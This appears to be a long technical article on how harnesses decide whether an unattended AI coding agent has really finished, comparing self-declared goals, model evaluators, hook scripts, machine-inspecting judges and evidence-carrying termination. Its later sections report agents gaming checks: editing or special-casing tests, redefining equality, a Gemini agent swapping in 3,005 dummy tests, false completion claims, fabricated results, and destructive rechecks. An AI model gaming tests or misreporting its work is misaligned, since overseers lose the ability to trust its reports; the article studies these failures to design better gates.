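(The paper prints 85 successes for Autopilot, but its outcomes would then add up to 1,055. Its percentages imply 80.)

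Autopilot made far fewer false claims, and the claims it did make were more reliable. It finished 32 tasks without declaring them complete, which was 29 percent of the tasks it finished. Earlier trials suggest one reason is that the agent sometimes completed the work but ran out of time before the last check.

However, most of the difference in the headline percentages comes from runs that never began. The plan audit blocked 866 of the 928 runs in the fourth row before the agent did anything. That leaves at most 184 runs in which an agent did any work, and the ten false completions are at least 5.4 percent of those. StateFlow had no plan audit, so comparing it with Deng's system cannot separate the effect of requiring executed checks from the effect of refusing to start, although Deng argues that the comparison isolates the checks because both systems move through states.

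Autopilot solved none of the real bug reports in 750 runs. It declared success five times, each time falsely, while StateFlow made 253 false claims on the same tasks. Deng attributes Autopilot's failure to solve any to the short time limit and the models' ability, but the audit must have blocked at least 683 of these runs, so they are weak evidence of what the agents could have fixed. On the small tasks, where Autopilot did most of its useful work, its false completion rate was 1.67 percent and StateFlow's was 3.33 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

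The count of ten may also be slightly low. Deng's breakdown of the stalls includes three runs that Autopilot marked as done but the grader did not. Adding them would raise the rate to 1.24 percent.

The experiment also produced false completions of its own. In the first attempt, both comparison systems appeared to make false claims in every run. The agent software had rejected a faulty setting and never started, but the scripts exited without an error and the test harness recorded the tasks as done. Deng noticed the problem because the 100 percent rate looked suspicious, and repeated all 2,100 runs.

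The guarantee made no difference with strong models and easy tasks. Deng gave seven small tasks to two frontier models, once with Autopilot and once with an ordinary loop, and all 28 runs finished correctly and declared success. In the large experiment, however, the weaker of these two models made false claims in 64.57 percent of its StateFlow runs. An agent that reports accurately on easy tasks may therefore still need a gate for hard ones.

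### Evidence-Carrying Termination

When a task ends in an answer, the harness must check whether the agent found that answer or made it up. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), which allows a run to end as complete only if a program can rebuild every required part of the answer from the recorded tool calls.

Suppose the engineer asks how many more orders came from Oslo in September than in August. ECT would handle the question as follows:

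1. The contract states what the answer must contain. Here it requires one number, calculated as the difference between two order counts, both for Oslo and one for each month. The agent cannot write or change the contract during the run.
2. The evidence ledger holds a receipt for each tool call. A receipt records which tool the agent called, whether the call succeeded, what value came back, and which city and month it concerned.
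3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate. It might claim that the answer is 12, cite receipts 4 and 7, and give the operation as subtraction. It also includes digital fingerprints of the task and the ledger, so the verifier can tell whether the certificate belongs to this run.
4. The verifier checks that the certificate contains everything the contract requires, and that the receipts exist, record successful calls and concern the right city and months. It then replays the calculation. If receipt 7 says 52 and receipt 4 says 40, the result is 12 and the run is complete.

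If the agent had claimed 21, the replay would have failed. If receipt 4 had concerned Bergen, the run would have failed the scope check. In either case, the verifier would have returned `CONTINUE` with a reason code, and the agent could have tried again. The verifier also returns `CONTINUE` with a reason code when it has an internal error. It uses no language model, but it can only replay operations from a fixed list, such as sums, differences and rankings.

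Liu first tested whether the verifier could recognize unfinished work, using artificial tasks that each had one correct ending and eight faulty ones. In some faulty endings, the agent had left out part of the answer, altered a value or cited a receipt that didn't exist. ECT accepted none of the 288 faulty endings as complete. An existing termination critic, whose code includes shortcuts that accept completion readily, accepted 252, as did a rule that relied only on the agent's completion signal. A language model that read the full record accepted only 56, but it also rejected 18 of the 36 correct endings. ECT and the existing critic accepted all 36.

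The result of 0 out of 288 mainly confirms that the verifier works as designed, because Liu built the faults around the obligations it enforces. When Liu switched off the check for missing parts of the answer, ECT wrongly accepted all 36 cases with a missing part.

A second experiment, on new artificial tasks, let the agents keep working after a refusal. Each run started from either a finished or an unfinished state. From the unfinished state, ECT stopped too early in 0 of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 for the existing critic inside its full control program. ECT also completed slightly more runs with proper support, 97 of 132 compared with 92. On three kinds of fault that were not in the first test, ECT stopped too early in 0 of 18 runs and the control program in 6 of 18.

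ECT took about two decision turns per run, compared with about one for the control program. On average, it used 4,653 more tokens (units of text a model processes), took 2.34 seconds longer and cost about a quarter of a US cent more. The runs involved at most four decisions, so these figures are a poor guide to the tokens, time and money a full night's work would take. They also leave out the time a person would spend writing the contract. Both experiments used a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nobody has reported an independent reproduction.

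### A wrong contract or a dishonest record

Both guarantees depend on the contract. If `services.txt` lists only 14 of the 15 services, the agent can upgrade those 14, pass every check and end the run as done. Neither the theorem nor a certificate would reveal the omission. Deng has a language model write the plan and tries to measure how often the plan falls short, whereas Liu assumes that the contract is adequate. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to draft a goal and then tightening it before activating it. For an unattended run, that review is the engineer's last chance to notice the missing service before the agent starts.

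The guarantees also depend on the record being accurate. In ECT, trusted code called an adapter turns tool calls into receipts. If a dishonest adapter invented a consistent set of receipts, the verifier would accept the result, because the digital fingerprints show only whether a certificate matches the ledger, not whether the ledger is accurate. Autopilot's soundness assumption has the same weakness, since it fails if an agent can rewrite a check so that it always passes. The logging contract reduces this risk by having the harness query the package manager, the CI service and the log store directly. But an agent that can write to the log store can fake the trial error that the harness looks for.

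## Who decides that the run is over

The logging contract lists what must be true by morning, but something has to read the results and decide whether they meet it. A harness can give that job to any of five judges.

| Judge | What it sees | What it can miss | What it adds to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The working agent | Everything it did and every result it got | Whatever its own tests missed | Almost nothing |
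| The same agent, told to recheck | The same, plus any new tests it runs | A requirement it has misread | More work by the main model |
| A second model that reads the transcript | The condition and whatever the agent has shown | Anything the agent never looked at | One call to a small model each time the agent tries to stop |
| A second model with access to the machine | The task and the current files, programs and data | A mistake it shares with the agent | A second agent's work, plus any repairs |
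| A script | Whatever its commands query | Anything its author did not think to test | An engineer's time to write it, then the time it takes to run |

### The agent that did the work

OpenAI leaves the decision to the working agent. Codex gained its `/goal` command on 30 April 2026, as Vaughan notes in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (2026), and the command became generally available three weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal is both the opening prompt and the completion criterion. When a turn ends with the goal still open, Codex starts another, provided that the budget allows it and no message from the user is waiting. (A turn here is everything the agent does before it would hand back control, which can take many passes through the loop.)

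The prompt for each new turn instructs the model to compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results and benchmark output, before marking it complete. OpenAI lets only the user or the system pause, resume or clear a goal, or stop it when the budget runs out. But the model decides when the goal is complete, and *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the state `achieved` as the agent's own assessment.

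Letting the working agent judge its own work has an advantage, because the agent can run a missing test as soon as it notices the gap. But it is also the judge most likely to repeat the original mistake, as Kimi did when it spent seven turns rechecking its console chip with the same flawed comparison. Because the model receives the demand for evidence as an instruction, the harness cannot check whether the audit was any good.

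DeepSeek acknowledges the same limitation in its open-source harness, which was published in August 2026 and is described in *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026). The harness passes one objective through a series of fresh agents, up to a maximum number of rounds, and its documentation calls completion "worker self-declaration". The harness checks that each declaration comes from the current round or from a person, so an agent left over from an earlier round cannot close the job, but the current agent can still be wrong that the job is complete.

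### A loop with no judge

Before these commands existed, engineers kept agents working with the Ralph loop. Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer, named it after the naive and eager Ralph Wiggum in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form, as he puts it in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering*, it is a loop in Bash, a command-line language. Second Brain's *Ralph Wiggum as a Software Engineer* (2026) gives the whole program:

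```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done
```

The colon is a command that always succeeds, so the loop keeps giving the same prompt file to a coding agent, here Sourcegraph's Amp, until somebody interrupts it. Even if the agent announces that it has finished, the loop starts it again. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* explains that each pass begins with an empty context and only the files on disk carry over. A Codex goal, by contrast, stays attached to one continuing conversation.

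Huntley's method relies on a person who studies the failures and improves the prompt between passes. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, recalls that he and others tried it largely on personal projects, where hitting a wall cost little. For an unattended run, the engineer can replace the colon with a check:

```bash
until ./check.sh; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done
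```

This version ends only when the script exits with code 0, which conventionally means success. If a colleague has already fixed the bug, the agent never starts. If the script crashes, the agent keeps working until it reaches its budget limit, which wastes money but doesn't produce a false completion. The script must be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

### Claude Code's `/goal`

Anthropic gives the decision to an evaluator, a model separate from the working agent. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes how a goal runs:

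1. The engineer types a condition of up to 4,000 characters. The condition doubles as the first instruction, and Claude starts work.
2. When Claude finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Anthropic's Haiku.
3. The small model returns a verdict and a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn with the reason as guidance. If it is "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. If it is "impossible", Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure.

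The evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what Claude has shown in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude's output can prove. Passing tests is a suitable condition because the test output becomes part of the conversation.

If the condition for the Oslo bug were "the fix is live", the evaluator would have to weigh Claude's account. A better condition would require Claude to print the latest commit on the main branch, the version each server reports and the shop's response to a trial order with postcode 0150. The evaluator could then notice a missing server or a rejected order. But if Claude had sent the order to a test copy of the shop, the transcript would show a successful order, and the evaluator would have to notice that it went to the test copy's address. If a colleague replaced the new version a minute after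 Claude checked, the transcript would not show it.

Osmani warns that this evaluator judges only whether the transcript shows that the work meets the stated rules, not whether the work is good. His own conditions name the tool whose output should determine whether the rules are met, and he has a separate agent verify the change.

If Claude has left a command running in the background, such as a long test suite, Claude Code skips the evaluation until a turn ends with no such work in progress. If Claude answers the evaluator several times in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop with the goal still set. The script that launched an unattended run should treat this as a stall, not a success.

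Anthropic describes the evaluator's token cost as typically negligible next to the main model's, but the documentation gives no error rate. In Liu's tests of Evidence-Carrying Termination, the language model that read the full record wrongly accepted some runs as complete and wrongly rejected others. That was a different model with different instructions, so its error rates may not apply here, but they are a reason to measure an evaluator's error rate before relying on it overnight.

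### A script that can refuse

`/goal` is a wrapper around a Stop hook, a rule that Claude Code applies whenever Claude is about to end a turn. An engineer can also write a Stop hook directly in a settings file, where it applies to every session in that file's scope. A Stop hook can run a script (a command hook), make one call to a model (a prompt hook), or start a second agent that can inspect files and run commands (an agent hook). Agent hooks are experimental, and Anthropic recommends command hooks for production.

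With a command hook, the Oslo check no longer depends on what Claude shows, because the script itself queries the hosting service for the commits on the main branch, checks the servers' version and places the trial order. If the script exits with code 0, it does not block Claude from stopping. If it exits with code 2, Claude Code makes Claude continue working and gives it the script's error message as feedback.

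If a hook script exits with any code other than 0 or 2 and hasn't printed a valid structured decision, Claude Code treats this as a fault in the hook, shows an error and lets Claude stop. Many test programs exit with code 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only runs the tests would let Claude finish while they are failing. A script that crashes because the log store is down can have the same effect. For some other hooks, the `onFailure` setting makes a fault block the action, but according to claude.nagdy.me, a third-party guide, it has no effect on Stop hooks. The engineer should therefore wrap the checks in a script that returns 0 after a clean pass and 2 after anything else.

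A script is also limited to what its author could express as a test. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a readability gate that passes a document if its sentences average no more than 25 words. Two people who run the gate on the same document will always get the same answer, but the document can pass and still be unreadable.

Under one definition, a gate is independent only if it is separate from the worker, doesn't read the worker's transcript and runs code that the worker cannot change. Claude Code's goal evaluator is separate but reads the transcript, so a persuasive description of the work can influence its decision. A hook script does not use that description, but it is not independent if the worker has permission to edit it.

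### Judges that inspect the machine

A second model with access to the machine can look for evidence that the agent never showed. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model, called the finish gate, to judge agents that do desktop work, such as editing spreadsheets and updating customer records. When the working agent calls the tool for finishing, the harness starts the gate and gives it the original task. The gate can run commands and read files on the machine, but the harness blocks it from making changes with the file editor.

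The gate never receives the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, or the expected answer. It must find the file or application data that the task names and reject evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If it finds a gap, it sends the agent back to fix it, for up to three rounds.

In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The gate rejected the work because the calendar's own storage held only eight. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, so an evaluator that saw only that file would have had no reason to reject the work.

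The researchers ran StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, and compared the gate's final verdicts with the benchmark's grader. The agent called the finishing tool on 105 of the tasks.

| Gate's final verdict | Task solved | Task not fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

The gate passed 68 of the 76 unsolved tasks, and these false accepts made up 71 percent of all its passes. The researchers judged that a structural check, such as whether the agent had saved its work in the right place, could have caught only 14 of them. Most of the rest involved wrong values or faulty reasoning. A gate that uses the same source as the agent and interprets it the same way will reach the same wrong answer, even if it has read nothing the agent wrote.

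The final verdicts don't show the corrections made before them. The gate sent 28 tasks back at least once, and six of those ended fully solved. When the researchers removed the gate, the share of tasks solved fell from 26.9 to 23.1 percent, a difference of four tasks. The gate helped the agent do better work, but an engineer who relied on its "pass" would usually have been wrong.

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with a more demanding evaluator. A planner turns a short prompt into a specification, and a generator builds the application in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what to build and how to verify it, and the generator and evaluator revise the proposal until they agree. Once the generator has built the work, the evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and tests its database and APIs. A sprint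 fails if the work falls below the threshold on any criterion. One sprint, for the level editor of a program for making video games, had 27 criteria.

The engineer who designed this harness had found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. A separate evaluator model was also too lenient in early runs. It found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. It took several rounds of this to get reasonable grading, and the tuned evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features. The argument for using a separate evaluator is that tuning it to be skeptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

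Building the game-making program with the full harness cost more than 20 times as much as building it with a single agent. The single agent's game ignored the player's input, while the harness's game worked, if roughly. This was one comparison, and the extra money also paid for a planner and a much larger application. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and ran the evaluator once at the end. The evaluator was still useful for work at the edge of the model's ability, but unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably alone. It may be hard to know before an overnight run which kind of task the agent has been given.

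### What rechecking and review achieve

The widest comparison of these arrangements is an October preprint, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They planned three attempts per model and task. Without added verification, the models solved an average of 55.1 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9 percent of the SWE-bench bugs.

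Some designs add instructions to verify the work at the start, and others send reminders while the agent is working. When the agent tries to finish, completion gates prompt it to inspect or test its work again, or simply tell it that the work is not accepted. The remaining designs use a critic, a separate model that starts with a fresh context, receives the task and can run its own tests in the agent's workspace. The critic reports what it finds, and the agent makes the repairs. The researchers used the inexpensive Qwen3.7-Plus as the critic for every coding model.

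| Design | Change on Terminal-Bench (points) | Cost against baseline | Change on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03 to 1.08 times | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 times |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90 to 1.12 times | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 0.89 times |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60 to 1.76 times for those that reject | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.56 times for those that reject |
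| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 times | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 times |

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. One completion gate, which asked the agent to run its work and check the result, raised Qwen3.8-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 12 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. With so few tasks, one extra success moves a model's score by about a point, so some of this variation is probably noise. The critic's average gains are more convincing because all four critic designs produced them on both benchmarks.

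Critics helped by trying cases the agent had not considered. In one task, an agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in a log. The pattern passed the agent's own tests, but the critic tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed it. The agent corrected the pattern and passed the grader.

Rechecking can also ruin finished work. One agent, prompted to recheck a system that publishes code from several branches, pushed test content to the live branches and left it there. It failed the task, which the same model had passed without the prompt. Another agent, told at the start to verify its work, deleted a deployment hook while preparing a test. The critics could examine the deliverable but had no permission to change it, so they were less likely to do this kind of damage themselves.

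StateAct hides the agent's account from the judge on principle, but the comparison by Zhang and colleagues found no consistent advantage in doing so. On Terminal-Bench, critics that received the full record of the agent's work did better than those that received only its changes. On SWE-bench Verified, the best result came from a critic that saw only the changes and worked from the task's requirements. In a third test, on visual and interactive work such as games, human raters preferred the results from critics that saw only the changes. The full record also made the critic 29 to 43 percent more expensive on the two coding benchmarks, so the changes alone are a sensible default.

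These figures measure how many tasks the agents solved, not how often they falsely claimed to have finished. Even the best critic design left about 35 percent of the Terminal-Bench attempts unsolved, and the main results do not show how many of those ended with a claim of success. If every attempt had ended with one, the share of false claims would have fallen from 45 to 35 percent, and someone would still need to read the results. In the designs with one round of review, the critic also doesn't examine the repair that follows its report, so its review is only advice. To use the critic as a gate, the harness would have to request another verdict after the repair and prevent the run from finishing without it.

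More review raised accuracy a little further. In a separate comparison on Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7 percent with one critic and one round, 65.8 percent with four critics, and 66.1 percent with four successive rounds. Four critics cost 1.33 times as much as one, including repairs, and 19 percent less than four rounds.

### Requiring two judges to agree

An engineer who has both a script and a model judge must decide how to combine them. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if both must pass, adding the model cannot increase false accepts, though it can increase false rejects.

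Suppose the two judges examine 100 pieces of unfinished work and 100 pieces of finished work, with these invented error counts:

| Rule | Unfinished work accepted | Finished work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Script alone | 20 | 5 |
| Model alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both must pass | 0 to 20 | 10 to 15 |
| Either may pass | 30 to 50 | 0 to 5 |

When the script and the model must both accept the work, the combination accepts at most the 20 unfinished pieces that the script accepts, however bad the model is. But it also rejects any finished work that either one rejects. If one acceptance is enough, the effects reverse, and a lenient model can approve work that the script rejected.

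The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. It holds even if an attacker plants text that makes the model approve everything, because the text has no effect on the script. The attacker could still make the model reject everything and keep the run from finishing.

The model helps only to the extent that it catches errors the script misses. If it wrongly accepts the same 20 pieces as the script, the combination accepts all 20, and the engineer has paid for the model without catching any more errors. The model is therefore best used on requirements the script cannot test, such as whether a customer would understand an error message.

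The theorem also compares verdicts on a fixed set of work, whereas an agent changes its work after each rejection. If the model wrongly rejects a correct fix that the script would have accepted, the agent might then break the fix in a way that neither check detects. The run would end in a false completion that the script alone would have avoided. Bhardwaj and colleagues also point out that the chance of a false accept grows with repeated attempts at the same gate. A limit on attempts reduces both risks.

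In Claude Code, an engineer can get this combination with a single script that runs the deterministic checks, calls the model only if they all pass, and repeats the whole sequence whenever Claude tries to stop. This is safer than setting a goal and adding a Stop hook that runs a script, because Claude Code clears the goal as soon as the evaluator judges it met. If the hook's script then makes Claude continue working, the evaluator may never check the final version. The single script also avoids paying for a model to evaluate work that has already failed its tests.

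## How a check can pass when the work is not done

A check can run correctly as written and still pass when the work has not been done. Suppose an online shop has been charging the wrong sales tax on some of its 400 products. An agent has to correct the product file overnight, and the harness won't let it finish until a check on the tax rates passes. Depending on how the engineer wrote the check, it could pass in any of six ways while the shop still charges the wrong tax.

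| What goes wrong | Example in the product file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The object is missing | The agent deletes every product with a wrong rate, so the check finds no wrong rates | Require all 400 original product numbers |
| The structure is there but the content is gone | Every product has a tax field, but the fields are blank | Require a valid rate in each field |
| The agent supplied the deciding value | The check looks for `tax_verified: true`, which the agent wrote | Compare each rate with a tax table the agent cannot edit |
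| The evidence is old or concerns something else | The check reads a report from before the last edit, or the test shop's file | Check the live file after the last edit |
| The agent edited the test or wrote code to fit it | The agent changes the expected rates, or corrects only the products named in the test | Restore the tests before running them, and add products the agent has not seen |
| The check covers too little | The check ignores products sold outside Norway | Add the missing products |

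### Missing and hollow objects

A check is vacuous if it passes when the thing it should examine is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues found many such checks in their own catalogue of 69 ready-made agent loops. One loop asks an agent to repair accounts that don't balance. The loop's gate tested whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both tests, because zero equals zero and no transaction lacks a category. An agent could finish in one attempt by emptying the ledger. The prompt told it not to delete rows, but the gate didn't enforce this.

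A check that requires debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category will pass when there are no transactions, because any rule about "every transaction" is then true. A reviewer who reads the check line by line will find nothing wrong, since both requirements are reasonable.

A gate can also pass work because its own search leaves it nothing to check. Another loop was meant to catch invented legal citations. Its gate searched the document for citations to a list of known law reports and checked each one it found. The search missed an invented case from a report that was not on the list, so the gate had no citations to reject and passed the document.

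The remedy is an existence test, so the accounting gate now lists the original transactions and fails if any is missing. This is better than requiring only that the ledger not be empty, because an agent could pass that check by keeping one row. But the engineer has to decide what must still exist. If the shop has discontinued three products, a check that requires all 400 will reject a correct file.

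An existence test can still pass a document that lacks the required content. Three gates in the catalogue, for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing agreements, passed documents that had all the required headings but no text under them. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already fixed this defect in a gate for operating manuals, but had not applied the fix to these three. An existence test has to check for what the requirement is about, which here is the text of each clause. Even that may not be enough, because in an earlier test of two of these gates, an agent kept the required heading and reversed the obligation under it.

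### Answers supplied by the agent

A check is self-attested if the party being judged supplied the value that decides the result. Adding an existence test does not make such a check any more reliable.

A check is vacuous if it passes when the work is missing. Requiring the work to exist as well fixes this. A self-attested check reads a value from the work and tests it. If the agent can choose that value, it can make the check pass whatever the state of the work. Requiring the work to exist doesn't help here, because the work already exists. In the tax example, the file contains all 400 products, each marked `tax_verified: true`, but many of the tax rates are wrong.

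A check should get the value it relies on from somewhere the agent cannot control. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness required every passing verdict to include an explanation, and tested whether the explanation was empty by calling the explanation's own function. A badly written gate could pass this test with an empty explanation whose version of that function returned "looks-fine". The harness now uses Python's built-in function, which the explanation cannot replace.

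A test can also pass because it uses a stand-in for real software. Many computers would have blocked the project's installer, but its test passed because it used an imitation of Python that accepted every installation, so it could not have detected the problem.

*IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) applies the principle to a whole development process. The method has eight phases with a gate after each, and a program outside the model controls the gates. The agent can request permission to move on but cannot grant it. When one version of the software lost this control, the model began reporting its own compliance, and Moreira withdrew that version. Moreira presents this as a single uncontrolled observation, so it provides little evidence of how often the problem occurs.

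### Old evidence and the wrong object

A result can be accurate but describe an earlier version of the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness was supposed to stop a run after several attempts that changed nothing, but six of its components compared the files with a snapshot from the start of the run. After the agent made one change, every later attempt looked like progress, so the rule could not stop the run.

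Evidence can also come from the wrong place. In the same project, an agent was asked to create a file in the current directory. It put the file in a private scratch directory and reported "Created and verified". The gate checked the current directory and rejected the work.

The `freshness` and `source_of_truth` lines in the logging contract guard against both problems. The harness could compute a digital fingerprint of the product file just before the check and compare it with the fingerprint of the file the shop is using.

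### Tests that agents edit or work around

An agent that can change a test can make it pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents did this by giving them tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. For example, the specification might describe a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test required it to classify 7 as not prime. Agents had instructions to follow the specification and to stop and report faulty tests, so they could pass only by breaking those instructions.

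GPT-5 passed the tests without doing the work on 54 percent of the tasks in one set based on real software bugs and 76 percent in another. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how many times the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. A few redefined the equality operator so that any comparison would succeed.

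The models date from 2025, so these rates are out of date, but the experiments with remedies are still useful. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, though not from cheating in other ways. Stricter wording had less predictable effects. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent on short programming puzzles, but only from 66 to 54 percent on the larger software tasks.

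In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating in much longer runs. They tested 13 pairings of model and harness on 20 large projects, such as building a spreadsheet program, with time limits of two to ten hours. They examined all 1,300 runs with the help of a language model. In 13.8 percent, the agent tried something that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2 percent (132 runs) it submitted work containing a deliberate attempt to get around the grader.

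GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26 percent of its 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent. How often a model cheats may also depend on the harness. In a separate analysis of failed runs on ten of the projects, cheating accounted for 57 percent of GPT-5.5's failures in the Terminus 2 harness and 24 percent in Codex.

One project was to rewrite Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, in the programming language Rust. The grader restored the original tests before running them and required at least 3,000 to pass. A Gemini agent decided that a genuine rewrite was infeasible and wrote a build script that would run after the restoration, erase the original tests and insert 3,005 dummy ones. Restoring the tests was not enough because the agent's code could still change them before they ran.

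None of the 132 exploits in *SWE-Marathon* earned credit. Its graders compared build tools with known fingerprints, kept some tests hidden, and used new inputs so that an agent could not return saved answers. For one task, the grader rebuilt the test program from the specification, so an agent that had written its code around the visible answers did not pass.

Most overnight jobs will have weaker defenses than the benchmark, whose maintainers used adversarial agents to look for exploits before release and patched the 12 they found. The result covers only the exploits that the researchers identified. Desai and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because some cheating leaves no trace. However, the model that helped judge the runs could also have flagged some that involved no cheating.

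How an evaluation scores cheating can change its headline result. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as METR's normal practice. If those runs count as successes, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the estimate as more than 270 hours. METR does not consider its test reliable for estimates that high.

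METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. R&D World notes that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its own report on the model. In August, METR reported that OpenAI agents in another evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked.

Even without tampering, an agent can pass the visible tests and leave the work unfinished if the tests cover too little of the goal. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this with 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The visible tests try each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

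*SpecBench* treats the gap as reward hacking, in which the agent pursues the score instead of the goal. But an honest agent can also write code whose features work separately and fail when a user combines them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this point explicitly, and counts a solution as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. In either case, an engineer should reject the work and add more tests, but after a hack she should also keep some of the tests where the agent can't access them.

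### Measuring a gate with planted defects

An engineer can estimate how often a gate is wrong by damaging good work on purpose and seeing what gets through. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They started with finished work that the gate accepted.
2. They made altered copies, called mutants. Some changes ruined the work, such as emptying a file, and others left it correct.
3. They labelled each copy as defective or correct according to the change they had made, before running the gate.
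4. They ran the gate and counted the share of defective copies it passed (false accepts) and the share of correct copies it failed (false rejects).

Both rates are necessary, because a gate that rejects everything has no false accepts.

The gate's author should not write the defects used to test it. An author who wrote the tax check without considering that an agent might delete products will probably overlook this again when testing the check, so the test won't reveal what the gate misses. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore generated most of the mutants with a program that was not allowed to read or run the gates, and an automatic test blocked any version that tried to do so. For the rest, they showed five coding agents the purpose of each loop and a finished piece of work, but not the gate, and asked for changes that met the literal requirement but defeated its purpose.

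The agents evaded checks in ways that the simple program could not have. One agent, told that every part of a program needed a test, wrote a test that checked nothing. A check that searched for exposed passwords missed one after an agent renamed the field from `password` to `passwd`. Other agents deleted a faulty item instead of repairing it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped, though some gates may be counted more than once. In 20 cases, a gate accepted defective work, and in another 14 it still did so after a partial repair. In 11 cases, a gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work, and in the remaining two it rejected correct work. The researchers describe all 47 as vacuous checks, which does not fit the two that were too strict.

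After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 defective mutants. Even at face value, that result is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 1.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The larger problem is that the same mutants had guided the repairs, so a good score was almost guaranteed.

The researchers then tested the unchanged gates on a new family of mutants. The new program removed the content of files but kept their structure, whereas the earlier one had destroyed whole files. The new mutants were documents with headings but no text, and programs whose functions did nothing. The gates accepted 14 of 60, or 23.3 percent (95 percent interval: 14.4 to 35.4 percent). In ten of those 14 cases, the gate checked "every" item in a collection that was now empty.

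The figure depends on how the mutants were labelled. The gates at first appeared to accept 21 of 67 defective mutants, but a review found that seven of the 21 were correct work. For instance, one requirement was that tests contain no fixed waiting times, and emptying the tests met it. The researchers removed those seven from the count but do not report a similar review of the 46 rejected mutants, some of which may also have been correct. Such a review could change the rate somewhat, but not the 14 confirmed failures.

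The zero and 23.3 percent figures come from testing one project's gates against that project's mutants, so neither is a general error rate for gates. Real agents may also make different mistakes. But the comparison shows that gates can score perfectly against familiar defects and still have a serious weakness.

The measurement of a gate's error rate needs checking too. At first, the researchers' test program ignored 24 of the loops because it could not run the kinds of gate they used. After the researchers fixed that, 84 of 233 mutants came back as "could not run" and were left out of the error rate, which made the gates look better than they were. A useful report therefore lists how many mutants the engineer planted and how many of them got a pass or fail result from the gate.

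The mutants alter only the agent's work, so they cannot reveal a fault in the harness that reads the gate's result. Two outside coding agents found the self-attested check on explanations by reading the harness's code.

### Ten attempts at the same gate

The risk of a false accept grows each time an agent tries the same gate again. If α is the chance that the gate wrongly passes one bad attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of m bad attempts passes is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

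With α = 5 percent, the gate has a 0.95 chance of catching one bad attempt and a 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, chance of catching ten in a row. The chance that at least one of the ten gets through is therefore about 40 percent.

| Bad attempts | Gate passes 5% of bad work | Gate passes 1% of bad work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

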